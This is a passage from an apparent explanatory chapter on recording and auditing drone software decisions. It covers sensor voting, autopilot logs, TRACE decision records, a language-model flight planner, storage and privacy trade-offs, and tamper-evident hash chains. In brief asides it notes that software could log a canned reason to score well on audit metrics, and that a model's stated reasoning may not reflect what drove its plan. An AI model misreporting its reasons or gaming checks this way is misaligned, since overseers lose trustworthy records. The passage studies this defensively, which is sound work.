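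The auditor would then need both versions of the lidar software and the landing rule, which would show whether a lidar reading alone could stop the motors. The test record would show whether anyone had tried the new version in rain before the flight. Each change might have looked reasonable to the people who approved it. A reviewer of the lidar update could see the danger if they also knew that the aircraft no longer had switches to check the lidar reading against.

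PX4's land detector shows why a hash of the code is not enough. The detector requires several conditions to hold at once, including low thrust and no vertical movement. If the drone has a distance sensor, the measured distance to the ground must also be under 1 metre. When a sensor is missing, PX4 treats the condition that depends on it as true, so removing a sensor can weaken the test without changing the code.

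### Two votes out of three

A majority vote among three sensors can make false detections of ground contact much rarer. Suppose each sensor wrongly indicates contact on one flight in 1,000, the faults are independent, and any false readings on the same flight coincide. If p is the probability that a given sensor is wrong on a flight, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three flights in a million.

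| Invented landing rule | False landings per million flights |
|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 1,000 |
| Any one of three sensors is enough | 2,997 |
| Two of three must agree, faults independent | 3 |
| Two of three must agree, a tenth of each sensor's faults hit all three | 102 |
| Two of three must agree, every fault hits all three | 1,000 |
| Two of three must agree, one sensor always wrong | 1,999 |

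Most of the benefit disappears when sensors fail together. If a tenth of the faults are shared, they cause 100 false landings per million flights, and independent faults add only about two more. Three lidars with the same faulty update in the same rain would do little better than one. A lidar and a mechanical switch share fewer causes of failure, because rain doesn't press a switch. With two switches and one lidar, though, mud or a hard jolt could affect both switches at once, and they would outvote a correct lidar.

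The last row resembles an MK27 whose lidar has failed completely. Either switch could then form a false majority with the lidar, which would happen on about one flight in 500. That rate is poor for an aircraft, but a drone that relied on the failed lidar alone would fall on every flight.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. The Aurora crash partly supports her point. That aircraft had squat switches, but either the switches or a spike in acceleration could idle the motors, so the switches could not prevent a false spike from idling them. It also carried a radar altimeter, which its landing rule did not use in that test. But under the two-out-of-three rule that Bloomberg's source described, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the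 motors unless a switch had also failed. If that description is accurate, the switches would probably have prevented both of Amazon's crashes.

Kudrna also told Bloomberg, as Claims Journal reported, that Amazon had since found ways to replicate the removed sensors. By her account, the drone now uses several kinds of sensor data, so a false lidar reading can no longer bring it down. She declined to describe how the system works. An auditor would want to know which inputs Amazon uses, how the software combines them, and whether dust or rain can cause errors in several at once.

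Amazon publicly attributed the fix to dust. It paused deliveries in January 2025 after finding that dust in Arizona could interfere with an altitude sensor, and said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. It also said it had "never experienced a safety event with it in service", which covers customer deliveries but not the test range. On 12 March, the FAA approved a test plan that covered updates to the altitude-sensing systems, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

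The Pendleton flight, in which an MK30 landed and then took off again, was on 21 February, after the December crashes and before this approval. The public record does not show which altitude software the drone was running. It might have had the old landing logic, the December update or a trial version of the fix, and an investigator would start in a different place for each.

### Fleets, closed parts and learning in flight

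When a company sends an update to its whole fleet, some drones may be switched off or out of contact, so different aircraft run different versions for a time. The inventory therefore has to list what each aircraft was running on each flight. Amazon was delivering to customers with MK30s when the two test drones crashed. Such a record would have let it check within minutes whether any of the delivery drones had the same update.

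An update shared across a fleet can make many aircraft fail in the same way, so releasing it to a few drones first limits the damage. After a crash, the operator should stop automatic updates until someone has copied the software from the surviving aircraft. Otherwise, the updates may erase the version under investigation from all of them.

A drone maker can identify the firmware in a supplier's closed component without being able to read it, by hashing the encrypted file. It can also keep a spare sensor with the same firmware for testing. If the supplier installs the firmware at the factory and never provides the file, the maker may have only a part number and a version label, and has to trust the supplier to change the label whenever the software changes. A purchase contract can require the supplier to report every change and to give investigators access to the source code after an accident.

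Models that keep learning in flight are the hardest to record, because their weights at the moment of a crash no longer match the hash taken at power-up. The drone could save copies of the weights as it flies. This takes almost no storage for a small adaptive controller with a few hundred numbers, but a network with 10 million four-byte weights takes up 40 megabytes, so saving it every second would produce 24 gigabytes in ten minutes.

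A method that needs less storage is to save the starting weights, the learning rule and every input the rule used, then recompute the later weights after the flight. Small differences in how processors round numbers can make the recomputed weights drift from the originals, so the drone should also save an occasional full copy for comparison. Recovering the network that was flying does not establish why the drone crashed, and the auditor would still have to show that what the network learned was the cause. An operator that cannot store this much data can turn learning off during flight and install the updated weights on the ground, as a new version with its own hash and approval.

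## Choosing what the drone records in flight

An exact copy of the drone's software does not show which situations the drone met during a flight, and nobody can add to the flight's records afterwards. Whoever configures the logger therefore determines which questions auditors can answer, but often chooses the settings with only motor tuning in mind.

### What autopilots log by default

The open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 both keep a flight log by default. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* describes a file that opens with the software version, the board type and the value of each parameter, followed by flight data. The flight data includes readings from the accelerometers, gyroscopes and satellite receiver, the autopilot's estimates of position and tilt, the battery voltage, and the output to each motor. Many of these are recorded several times a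 second or faster. For tilt, heading and altitude, the log records both the desired and achieved values, so an auditor can find when the drone stopped following its controller.

Other messages appear only when something changes. A mode message gives the new flight mode and a code for the reason, such as a command from the pilot's transmitter or a failsafe. An error message gives the subsystem and what happened to it. For nearby air traffic, separate codes show whether the drone reported it to the pilot, climbed or descended, moved sideways, or returned home. ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* lists more than 30 codes for what armed or disarmed the drone (enabled or disabled its motors), including a low battery, a breached boundary and a completed landing. PX4's default log records much the same information.

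Entries like these could distinguish between the possible explanations for the Pendleton flight of February 2025, in which an Amazon MK30 landed and then took off again. ArduPilot logs one event when its software classifies the drone as landed and another when it classifies the drone as airborne. On an ArduPilot drone, a missing landing event would suggest that the software never detected the ground. A landing event followed by the next mission command would suggest that the software treated the delivery as finished. A jolt in the accelerometer readings followed by a false height estimate would point to a disturbed sensor. A person's command would normally appear as a separate message.

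The codes don't always show who acted. For example, one arming code is used for any command that arrives over MAVLink, the protocol that drones use to exchange messages with other computers. That command could come from a person at a ground station or a program on the drone's companion computer, and an auditor would need other records to tell which.

According to PX4's *Logging*, the autopilot by default starts a log when the drone arms, stops it when the drone disarms, and opens a new file for the next arming. If a drone lands, disarms, and then unexpectedly arms again, the default log omits the time on the ground, when the cause may have arisen. Changing one setting makes PX4 log from power-up to shutdown. By default, ArduPilot also doesn't start logging until the first arming.

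### What the default logs leave out

These logs contain the most information about the hand-written layers that estimate the drone's state, run its failsafes and drive its motors. They contain much less about perception and planning, which raise many of the hardest questions.

ArduPilot can log the distance to the nearest object in each of eight sectors around the vehicle, at several vertical angles. An auditor can learn from this that something was 4 metres to the left, but not whether a vision network had classified it as a person, a tree or nothing. According to an older list of PX4 settings, PX4 logs messages about computer vision and collision avoidance only if the user switches on a separate set. But the images and the network's output are often on the companion computer, and an auditor can't learn from the autopilot's documentation what the drone's maker chose to save there.

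A useful perception record would include objects the software dismissed. Suppose a network gives a cart a confidence of 0.45 and the planner ignores anything below 0.5. If the log holds only accepted detections, the cart is absent, just as if the network had found nothing. An auditor then couldn't tell from the log whether to review the threshold or improve the training data. Saving 20 candidate objects ten times a second, at 50 bytes each, takes 10 kilobytes (KB) a second, a fifth of PX4's normal logging rate.

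Planner logs have a similar gap. BendyRuler, one of ArduPilot's avoidance planners, searches for a clear heading that still leads towards the destination. It logs the heading it chose, the path's margin from the nearest obstacle, and whether it resisted a change of direction, but not the headings it rejected. If the drone turned 40 degrees to pass a tree and flew over a playground, the log would not show whether BendyRuler had rejected a 20-degree turn because of a real branch or a false sensor return.

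An auditor can sometimes recompute the missing options. BendyRuler is hand-written, so the same code with the same settings and inputs should reject the same headings. But the log must contain those inputs in enough detail, and one distance per 45-degree sector is too coarse if the planner used a finer map. Saving the options at the time is safer and often takes little storage. For an emergency landing, a table of 50 candidate spots would take up 2 KB, at 40 bytes for each spot's position, size, score and reason for rejection. A table like that would have supplied the information missing from Amazon's statement about its sidewalk landing in October 2025.

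### Why recording everything can backfire

*RVPLAYER*, a 2022 paper by Choi, Cheng and Zhang on investigating accidents with drones and other robotic vehicles, reports that logging every message type would produce 13.82 gigabytes (GB) a day on PX4 and 5.30 GB on ArduPilot. A 32 GB card would hold about six days of ArduPilot data, or a little over two days of PX4 data, with no room for video or audio. PX4's estimate for its default logging is around 50 KB a second, or 4.3 GB for a full day in the air.

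Storage is cheap, so the processor is often the tighter limit on what a drone can record. A control loop may run 400 times a second, and each pass has to finish on time or the drone flies badly. The autopilot gives writing to the memory card low priority, so it drops log entries when it is busy. Choi and colleagues turned on two detailed logging options on a drone with a slow processor, one for fast attitude data and one for the controllers' internal terms, and found that 85.6% of log events were missing. The losses may be uneven, since they happen on the passes with the most work to do, and those could coincide with an emergency. Drones with newer processors should lose fewer entries, but turning on more options can leave an auditor with less evidence.

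Memory cards cause gaps too. PX4's developers found that most of the cards they tested pause several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds each time. During a 300-millisecond pause, the drone has to hold 15 KB of data in a memory buffer with the default log, or about 48 KB if it logs every message type. If the buffer fills up, the excess is lost. ArduPilot counts missed entries, so an auditor can tell that the record is incomplete, but not what the missing entries contained.

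Both autopilots also delete old logs to make room. On an 8 GB card with default settings, PX4 has about 6 GB for logs, or 33 hours of flight. A drone that flies three hours a day would lose its oldest log after about 11 days. That may be too soon if a problem began many flights before it had a visible effect. Choi and colleagues describe an attacker who raises a control parameter on a delivery drone from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies normally for several days, then crashes when it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust. The log of the last flight would still list the altered value, but the log showing when the command arrived might have been deleted.

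### From flight recorder to decision recorder

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", a counterpart to an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Winfield and colleagues later wrote a draft open standard for social robots, which covers sensor data, movements and control decisions.

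The proposal makes recording a duty of the designer, whereas the default logs are meant as an aid to debugging. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "relevant". An airliner's flight recorder stores a fixed list of quantities that investigators have refined over decades. A drone's neural network may have millions of internal values, and storing all of them would produce a vast file that nobody could read, so someone still has to choose which ones an investigator will need.

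IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, organizes the choice by who needs the information. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A drone with a detailed log that only investigators can open could score well for them but badly for the public. Buyers can use the levels to specify what a new drone must provide, and assessors can use them to grade an existing one. The standard doesn't specify which level a given drone should reach, and makers choose the format of the records.

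### What a decision record contains

A decision record contains an action, the evidence for it, the alternatives and the stated reason. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) sets out a detailed design for such records, called TRACE. TRACE divides a robot's software into four layers and requires each layer to record information for an auditor.

The perception layer records every detected object with its position, a confidence for each class it might belong to, and the sensors and regions of the image that support the detection. The belief layer links those objects to conclusions that no sensor measures directly, such as "aisle blocked", and attaches probabilities. The action layer stores the chosen command, the alternatives, the reason for the choice, and the conditions that would have led to a different one. The verification layer compares the intended action with what the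 robot did. On each decision cycle, TRACE combines all this into one audit record:

T = ⟨t, E, B, a*, δ, flags⟩

The drone records the time (t), the set of detected objects (E), its belief state (B), the chosen action (a*) with the alternatives and the reason for the choice, the deviation between intended and actual behaviour (δ), and flags that mark discrepancies.

In one of Temel's simulated cases, a warehouse robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away and stopped. The record lists a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason, along with two counterfactuals: the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. An auditor can test these, for example by giving the same planner a distance of 2 metres and checking whether it slows down.

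Temel defines three measures of how complete the records are. An invented drone that picks a landing spot shows how they work.

**Evidence traceability** is the share of factors in a decision that the record links to a sensor reading:

ET = factors with a documented link ÷ all factors in the decision

Suppose the drone chose its spot because the ground was free of people, the surface was flat, the battery could last the distance, and the wind was light. If the record links the first three factors to readings from the camera, the lidar and the battery monitor but has no source for the wind, ET is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A second version gives partial credit, so if a full chain has three levels and the wind entry has two of them, the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or about 92%.

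**Temporal continuity** is the share of a period that the records cover:

TC = 1 − total length of gaps ÷ length of the period

Over a 60-second descent with gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, TC is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 60, or 98%. A drone can still hit something in 0.8 seconds, so an auditor should look at where the gaps fall before trusting the percentage.

**Decision reconstructability** is all or nothing. A decision scores 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, and 0 if any of them is missing:

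DR = [action logged] × [alternatives logged] × [reason logged]

If two of the drone's 20 decisions lack a reason and another lacks alternatives, the other 17 score 1 and the overall figure is 85%.

### How much the TRACE test shows

Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse with five scenarios, including a clear path, a nearby pedestrian and a forklift on a collision course. Each scenario ran for 100 decision cycles, so all five amount to 50 seconds of operation at ten cycles a second. Temel reports 98.6% traceability, 99.0% continuity and 98.1% reconstructability, with about 0.12 milliseconds of computing overhead per cycle.

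Some of these figures are inconsistent. Temel states that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which leaves 95.4% that were, not 98.1%. Each scenario has 100 decisions scored 0 or 1, so its percentage should be a whole number, but the results include 96.6% and 98.2%. For continuity, four scenarios at 100% and one at 99% average 99.8%, not 99.0%.

A larger problem is that the simulator's settings largely determine the results. Temel set the simulator to cut off the stated reason in 2% of cases and to fail to produce counterfactuals in 2.5%. A record escapes both faults with probability 0.98 × 0.975, or about 95.6%, so these settings alone predict about 22 failures in 500. The test found 23. This confirms that the simulator applied its settings, but it provides no estimate of how often a real drone with a busy processor and a slow memory card would lose the same data. (Strictly,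 the formula for reconstructability does not mention counterfactuals. If only the missing reasons counted, the expected score would be 98%, which may be where the published figure comes from.)

The comparison with other methods is weaker still, because Temel estimated their scores from their designs without running them. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. They get 0% for continuity because they don't keep a log, but this isn't a fair test because they weren't designed to keep one. An engineer could use SHAP on images that TRACE had saved.

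Temel acknowledges several limits, including idealised sensors, timings from a simulation, and no check on whether investigators would find the records useful. The paper calls the records immutable, but its design includes no mechanism to prevent or reveal later edits.

Even a perfect score on all three of TRACE's measures would show only that the software logged a reason, not that the reason was the real one, because TRACE computes the measures only from what is in the log. For example, a landing program could write "largest clear area" after every choice, whatever the network behind it computed, and still score 100% on reconstructability if it also listed the action and some alternatives.

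The traceability score can rise even as the record gets worse. In the landing example, the unsupported wind factor reduced the score to 75%. If the programmer deletes the wind from the record, the three remaining factors all have links and the score rises to 100%, although the wind influenced the choice as much as before. Deleting unsupported factors would be the easiest way for a drone maker to meet a traceability target.

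The risk is smaller when the drone chooses by hand-written rules, because the program can log the comparison that determined the result. With a learned component, the evidence may end at an entry such as "lidar points, classified as pedestrian", which records the input and the output but not why the network connected them. An auditor who needs more has to test the stated reason, for instance by changing the factor it mentions and rerunning the planner.

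TRACE also needs software that exposes its intermediate results. Temel expects that most modern robots already do this, since engineers use these results for debugging. That may be true of drones built from separate modules, but an end-to-end network has no list of alternatives to save.

### When a language model plans the flight

Some experimental drones use a large language model to turn a spoken or written request into a flight plan. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes one that runs on PX4. The model receives the request, the drone's current state and a list of detected objects. It replies once, with its reasoning followed by an ordered list of commands from a fixed set. Ordinary software then carries out the commands one by one and consults the model again only if a command fails. A separate safety layer limits the altitude and rejects any movement outside a set boundary.

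This design makes planning unusually easy to log. If the request is to take off to 5 metres and move forward 3 metres, the plan contains two commands, takeoff(5) and forward(3). The mission log keeps the model's reasoning, the plan, the result of each step and the drone's final state. An auditor can compare the request with the plan to see whether the model produced the wrong plan, and the plan with the results to see whether the drone failed to carry it out.

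Uysal and colleagues tried 108 requests in simulation. They did not set out to measure success rates, and they have not yet flown the system on a real drone. The failures they describe show that the log should contain the plan, the snapshot of the scene that the model used to write it, and the time of the snapshot. If a person walks into the path after the snapshot, the system reacts only if a command fails. An auditor who knew only where the person was at the time of the collision might think the plan reckless, even if it was sensible given where the person had been when the model wrote it.

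The drone's log should identify the exact version of the language model, the full text of its input, and any settings that introduce randomness. Otherwise, an engineer who repeats the request may get a different plan and be unable to tell whether the model or the situation had changed. If the safety layer lowers a requested altitude from 80 metres to 50, the log should include both numbers. When a plan fails and the model writes another, it should keep the failed plan too.

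A single reply from the model usually contains only one plan. Unless the model's reasoning lists other options, the log has no alternatives, and TRACE's formula would give the decision a reconstructability score of 0. An engineer could raise the score to 1 by instructing the model to list two rejected plans every time. But the model might generate those plans only because it was instructed to, and written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an answer.

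No common log format covers the whole path from camera to motor. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in critical systems such as power grids, vehicles and drones, points out that vehicle cybersecurity rules demand traceability without specifying how to join perception, reasoning, action and human approval into a single record. It lists the questions such a record would have to answer. The table applies most of them, plus one about alternatives, to the three kinds of log described so far.

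| Question | ArduPilot flight log | TRACE record | PEACE mission log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the drone perceive? | Distances to nearby objects | Objects, confidence and sensor evidence | Detected objects and their positions |
| What produced the decision? | Flight mode and reason code | Links from evidence to action | The model's plan and each command |
| Which limits did the software check? | Failsafes that triggered | Only if part of the stated reason | Altitude and boundary failures |
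| What did it choose? | Commands, modes and motor outputs | Command | Plan and result of each step |
| What did it reject? | Nothing for avoidance headings | Alternatives and conditions for choosing them | Nothing, unless the model mentions it |
| Did a person approve? | Pilot commands, but no approvals | No dedicated field | The original request, but no approval |

A maker could combine all three, because they cover different layers. The autopilot's log would show the drone's movements, a TRACE-style record would show the results from the perception and planning software, and a mission log would show a person's instructions. The records need a common clock, since an offset of half a second could make a detection appear to follow the manoeuvre that it caused.

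Al-Refai and colleagues also want the record to show whether the component that acted was authenticated, so that nobody can pass off an intruder's command as the planner's. Neither TRACE nor PEACE describes a way to record this.

### A storage budget for ten drones

The cost of keeping such records depends mostly on whether they include images. Suppose an operator has ten drones that each fly three hours a day, and keeps all their records for 180 days, close to the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act. The operator would then be storing records of 5,400 hours of flight.

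| Record | Per flight hour | Ten drones, 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| PX4's default log | 0.18 GB | 1.0 TB |
| All PX4 message types | 0.58 GB | 3.1 TB |
| TRACE-style records, 5 KB each, ten a second | 0.18 GB | 1.0 TB |
| Compressed video, four cameras at 5 megabits a second each | 9 GB | 49 TB |
| Uncompressed colour images, one camera, 640 × 480 pixels, ten a second | 33 GB | 179 TB |

The default log and the decision records together would fit on one ordinary 2-terabyte (TB) disk, so storage cost is a weak reason for a small operator not to record what its planner rejected. A very large fleet would need much more storage. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots running all day would produce more than 30 petabytes (30,000 TB) of decision records in six months, and hopes that compression could reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes.

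Compressed video takes a lot of storage and transmission time, even for ten drones. Each drone would record 27 GB a day, nearly filling a 32 GB card, and sending the fleet's daily 270 GB over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take six hours. Compression also discards fine detail from the images the network processed. A thin wire that was faintly visible in the original image might vanish from the saved copy, and an engineer who ran the detector on that copy could wrongly conclude that it couldn't have detected the wire in flight. Keeping the original images avoids this problem but produces nearly 15 times as much data per camera in this example.

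**Continuous recording** keeps everything, so nobody has to decide in advance what will matter later. It is the best choice for the flight log and the decision records. For video, the operator usually has to either reduce the quality or keep the footage for only a short time, in which case it may be gone before a complaint arrives.

**Event-triggered recording** keeps a rolling buffer and saves it only when a trigger event occurs. Saving the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each event produces 150 MB per event from four cameras. At five events per flight hour, the fleet's video shrinks from 49 TB to about 4 TB. Choi and colleagues apply a related idea to flight data, logging in detail only when the drone departs from its predicted motion. In their delivery-drone example, this reduced the volume from 4.04 GB to 0.17 GB a day.

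If a drone saves video only when something triggers it, the choice of trigger determines which events go unrecorded. A drone that saves video only when it detects an obstacle has no video of the obstacles it fails to detect, which are the cases an audit of perception most needs. Physical triggers, such as a sudden jolt or an unexpected change of course, help because they don't depend on the vision network. The drone that cut an internet cable in Waco in November 2025 would probably have set off a physical trigger, but a drone that missed the same cable by half a metre without detecting it would not.

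An operator can partly fill this gap by also saving a random sample of video. Keeping 1% of flight time would add 54 hours, or about half a terabyte, over the 180 days. Any one unnoticed near miss has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. But if there were 100, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%, and engineers could use the sample to estimate how often the network misses things.

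**Tiered recording** keeps full detail for a short time and less after that. Temel proposes complete records for 24 hours, then complete records of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest, with compressed archives for legal purposes. Unlike lossless compression, summarizing permanently discards information. If a resident reports on Thursday that a drone flew low over her children on Monday, only a summary will be available unless the software flagged that flight by itself.

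A longer first stage would suit a delivery operator better, since complaints take time to arrive. The ten-drone fleet could keep all its video for a week, which needs about 1.9 TB at any time. It could keep the flight logs, the decision records, the triggered clips and the random sample for the full 180 days. The total is about 8.5 TB, compared with about 51 TB for keeping everything. The operator should be able to stop deletion for a flight as soon as anyone reports a problem. It also needs to copy the data off the drones regularly, because an autopilot that deletes its oldest files to make room may delete data that the retention plan requires.

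### The privacy cost of video

A delivery drone's cameras record gardens, windows, children and number plates, and most of the people they film have not ordered anything. Keeping the footage for six months creates a record of private life along every route, which employees could misuse, thieves could steal, and the police could request in cases unrelated to flying. EU data protection law treats footage of identifiable people as personal data, which an organisation may keep only as long as it needs to for a stated purpose. The possibility that footage might be useful in a future audit is a weak basis for keeping all of it.

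A drone's records can compromise privacy even without video. A flight log with the coordinates and time of each delivery can show when someone was at home, and a language-model planner's log may contain a person's request word for word. These records need access controls too, though they reveal far less about bystanders than video does.

Blurring faces before storage can help protect privacy, but it alters the evidence. A network that runs on the blurred images may no longer detect the people it detected in flight. Blurring also relies on its own detector, and if that detector has the same weaknesses as the drone's, it will not blur the people the drone failed to detect. An operator could keep a blurred copy for routine reviews and an encrypted original that two people have to unlock together after an incident. PX4 already supports encrypted flight logs, but video on a companion computer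 has to be encrypted separately.

Another option is to save only the detections, such as "person, 6 metres ahead, confidence 0.9", and discard the images. This protects bystanders' privacy well and takes very little space, but an auditor can't find objects the network missed, because the record contains only what the network detected. If the drone nearly hit a person it hadn't detected, the record would contain no sign of them, and they would have no footage to prove they were there.

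## Protecting the record and recovering it after a crash

Even if a drone records everything an auditor needs, the record can be lost or altered before the auditor sees it. The memory card may burn, the autopilot may overwrite the file, or someone may edit the log.

### Ways to lose a record

A crash can destroy the memory card or computer that holds the record. Even if both survive, the last moments may be missing, because a power failure erases any entries still in the autopilot's memory buffer. More can be lost if the software wrongly detects a landing in mid-air and disarms the drone, because PX4's default log would then end before the drone hit anything.

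Overwriting often happens on the ground after a crash. A technician who switches on a recovered drone to see whether it still works may start a new log that overwrites an old one.

Other losses are deliberate. An operator facing a lawsuit or a maker whose software is under suspicion has a motive to change a log. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on checking automated decisions, notes that attackers who break into a computer commonly rewrite its logs to hide what they did. Most flight logs are ordinary files, and anyone who knows the format can change a recorded distance from 4 metres to 14 in a few seconds.

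A complete and genuine log may still be unreadable if only the maker knows the format. The four bytes 41 20 00 00 mean 10.0 if they store a decimal number and 1,092,616,192 if they store a whole number, and nothing in the bytes shows which is right. PX4 publishes its log format, so anyone can write a program to read its logs. If a maker keeps its format secret, investigators have to ask the maker to interpret evidence about its own product. They can partly check the answer by flying an identical drone with an independent tracker on board, then comparing the tracker's data with the maker's decoding of the log from that flight.

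### Linking the entries

The hashes that identify software files can also protect a log. An operator could hash the whole file after landing and give the result to someone else, but a drone that crashes may never finish its file. A single hash also shows only that something changed, not where. A hash chain avoids both problems by hashing each entry together with the hash before it:

Hₙ = SHA-256(Hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

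This makes the log tamper-evident, which means that an auditor can detect a later change, although nothing prevents one.

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It adds the previous hash to the new entry, squares the sum, and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the chain starts from 0, and three log entries record a drone's distance to the nearest person as 12, 4 and 9 metres.

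1. The first entry gives 0 + 12 = 12. The square is 144, so the hash is 144.
2. The second gives 144 + 4 = 148. The square is 21,904, so the hash is 904.
3. The third gives 904 + 9 = 913. The square is 833,569, so the hash is 569.

The operator later changes the 4 to 14, to hide how close the drone came.

| Entry | Original distance | Original hash | Altered distance | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
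| 1 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 144 |
| 2 | 4 | 904 | 14 | 964 |
| 3 | 9 | 569 | 9 | 729 |

If the operator changes only the distance, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 964, but the log has 904. If the operator also replaces 904 with 964, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 729 and the log has 569. Deleting the second entry also causes a mismatch, because the auditor then gets 409 for the third hash and the log still has 569.

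But if the operator also replaces 569 with 729, every hash in the log is correct. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can edit the file can rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards. Someone outside the operator's control, such as an insurer or a regulator, therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the insurer has 569 and the log now ends in 729, the insurer can tell that the log was altered. It doesn't need the earlier hashes, because the last one depends on all of them, and it learns nothing about the flight until somebody produces the log.

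Unlike SHA-256, the toy function is far too weak for real use. Replacing the 4 with 208 also gives a hash of 904, so a forger could make that change without altering the rest of the chain.

If the drone sends its latest hash to the insurer only after landing, an operator who intercepts the data first can rewrite the record of the whole flight. Sending a 32-byte hash every ten seconds adds about 12 kilobytes (KB) per flight hour and limits undetectable changes to whatever the drone recorded after the last hash that arrived, though in a crash that could be the most important part. A shortened log is also hard to spot without an outside copy, because a chain that stops at 569 looks as complete as one that stops at 904.

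A hash cannot show that an entry was true when the drone wrote it. A hash chain would have preserved the false lidar readings that reportedly brought down two Amazon drones in December 2024. It also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged.

### Events that never reach the log

Omissions are hardest to detect when the software under investigation controls its own logging. *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in NASA's core Flight System (cFS), open-source software that more than 40 NASA missions have used. A spacecraft running cFS has separate applications for tasks such as navigation and camera control, and an event service that stores their messages and sends them to the ground. Any application can tell the service to discard certain events instead of logging them. An application can also post an event under another application's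 identifier or erase the stored log.

Vanlyssel and colleagues wrote a malicious application and ran it in NASA's spacecraft simulator. In one experiment, the application sent a command to a device that a different application normally controls. The device executed the command, and neither the logs nor the data at the ground station reliably showed which application had sent it. The malicious application used only the access that every cFS application gets.

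They then compared four other flight-software frameworks, including F Prime, which flew on NASA's Mars Helicopter, and found no mandatory, protected audit trail in any of them. This evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from documentation, and individual missions may have added their own protection. The experiments also start with malicious code already on board, so they don't show how likely it is to get there. The five frameworks did not include PX4 or ArduPilot.

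The warning still applies to any drone whose modules report on themselves. If a planner can suppress its own events, a hash chain added afterwards will protect a record that is already incomplete. An attacker could cause such a gap, but so may a programmer who silences a repetitive warning message to save space.

Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend recording actions at points that software cannot bypass, such as the messaging system and the access to hardware, along with the verified identity of the component that made each request. On a drone, a logger between the planner and the autopilot could copy and number every command, whether or not the planner reported it. A gap in the numbering would reveal a missing command. The logger could not capture a landing spot that the planner evaluated and rejected, because the planner would not have sent a message about it.

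### Signing a reading before the operator can change it

An operator could also invent an entire flight, chain the false entries together, and send the last hash to an insurer. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence that the entries came from a particular drone, which digital signatures can provide. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But the operator owns the drone and could normally copy a private key stored on it.

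*AliDrone*, by Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, describes a 2018 prototype that keeps the private key in a protected part of the drone's processor, where the hardware maker creates it. The operator's software can ask for a signed GPS reading, but it can't read the key or change the reading before the protected program signs it. An auditor with the public key can detect any later change to the position or the time.

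AliDrone uses these readings to prove that a drone stayed out of a no-fly zone. It assumes that the drone cannot exceed 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres a second), the US limit. If the drone was at one signed position at time t₁ and another at time t₂, it could have visited a third point in between only if

d₁ + d₂ ≤ v(t₂ − t₁)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from that point to the two signed positions, and v is the maximum speed. All the points that satisfy this condition form an ellipse. If the ellipse doesn't touch the zone, the drone can't have entered it.

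Suppose the two positions are 100 metres apart. If the readings are 3 seconds apart, the drone could have flown at most 134 metres between them, and so strayed no more than 45 metres to either side of the straight line. It could not have entered a zone that begins 60 metres to the side. If the readings are 10 seconds apart, the drone could have strayed up to 218 metres, so an auditor can no longer rule out that it entered the zone.

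Under AliDrone's rules, the auditor treats an insufficient alibi as a violation. This gives the operator a reason to keep the record complete, even though missing data usually helps whoever controls a record. The rule can also punish an innocent operator. In one test, the GPS receiver missed an update while 25 feet (8 metres) from a zone, which left a gap in the alibi.

Liu and colleagues tested AliDrone by driving it in a car. Signing takes processing time, so AliDrone signs readings less often when it is away from a no-fly zone. On a 12-minute drive away from an airport's no-fly zone, it needed 14 signed readings, compared with 649 for a system that signed about one a second. On a one-mile drive past 94 small zones around houses, signing two readings a second left 39 gaps in the alibi, and signing three a second left nine. AliDrone did as well as a system that signed five a second, the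 receiver's maximum rate, while using an average of 1.5% of the processor's capacity.

That figure is for 1,024-bit keys, which US government standards had already ruled out for new signatures. With 2,048-bit keys, the prototype could not sign five readings a second. Liu and colleagues suggest that a drone could instead keep its readings in protected memory and sign them all at once. This might work for checking compliance with no-fly zones, but a drone that crashed before signing would leave no signed record.

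The signature also doesn't guarantee that the position was correct. Someone could transmit false GPS signals, or replace the receiver with a device that supplies false positions, and the protected program would sign them. Liu and colleagues suggest building the GPS chip into the protected hardware to prevent the receiver from being replaced. The same limit would apply if a maker extended the method to decisions. A signed entry reading "no person detected" would be good evidence of the vision network's output, but a person might still have been there.

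A full set of signed positions would let a dishonest auditor track every delivery. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues propose encrypting each reading with its own key. If a resident complains about a drone at 3:15, the operator hands over only the keys for the readings just before and after that time.

### Proving a decision without publishing it

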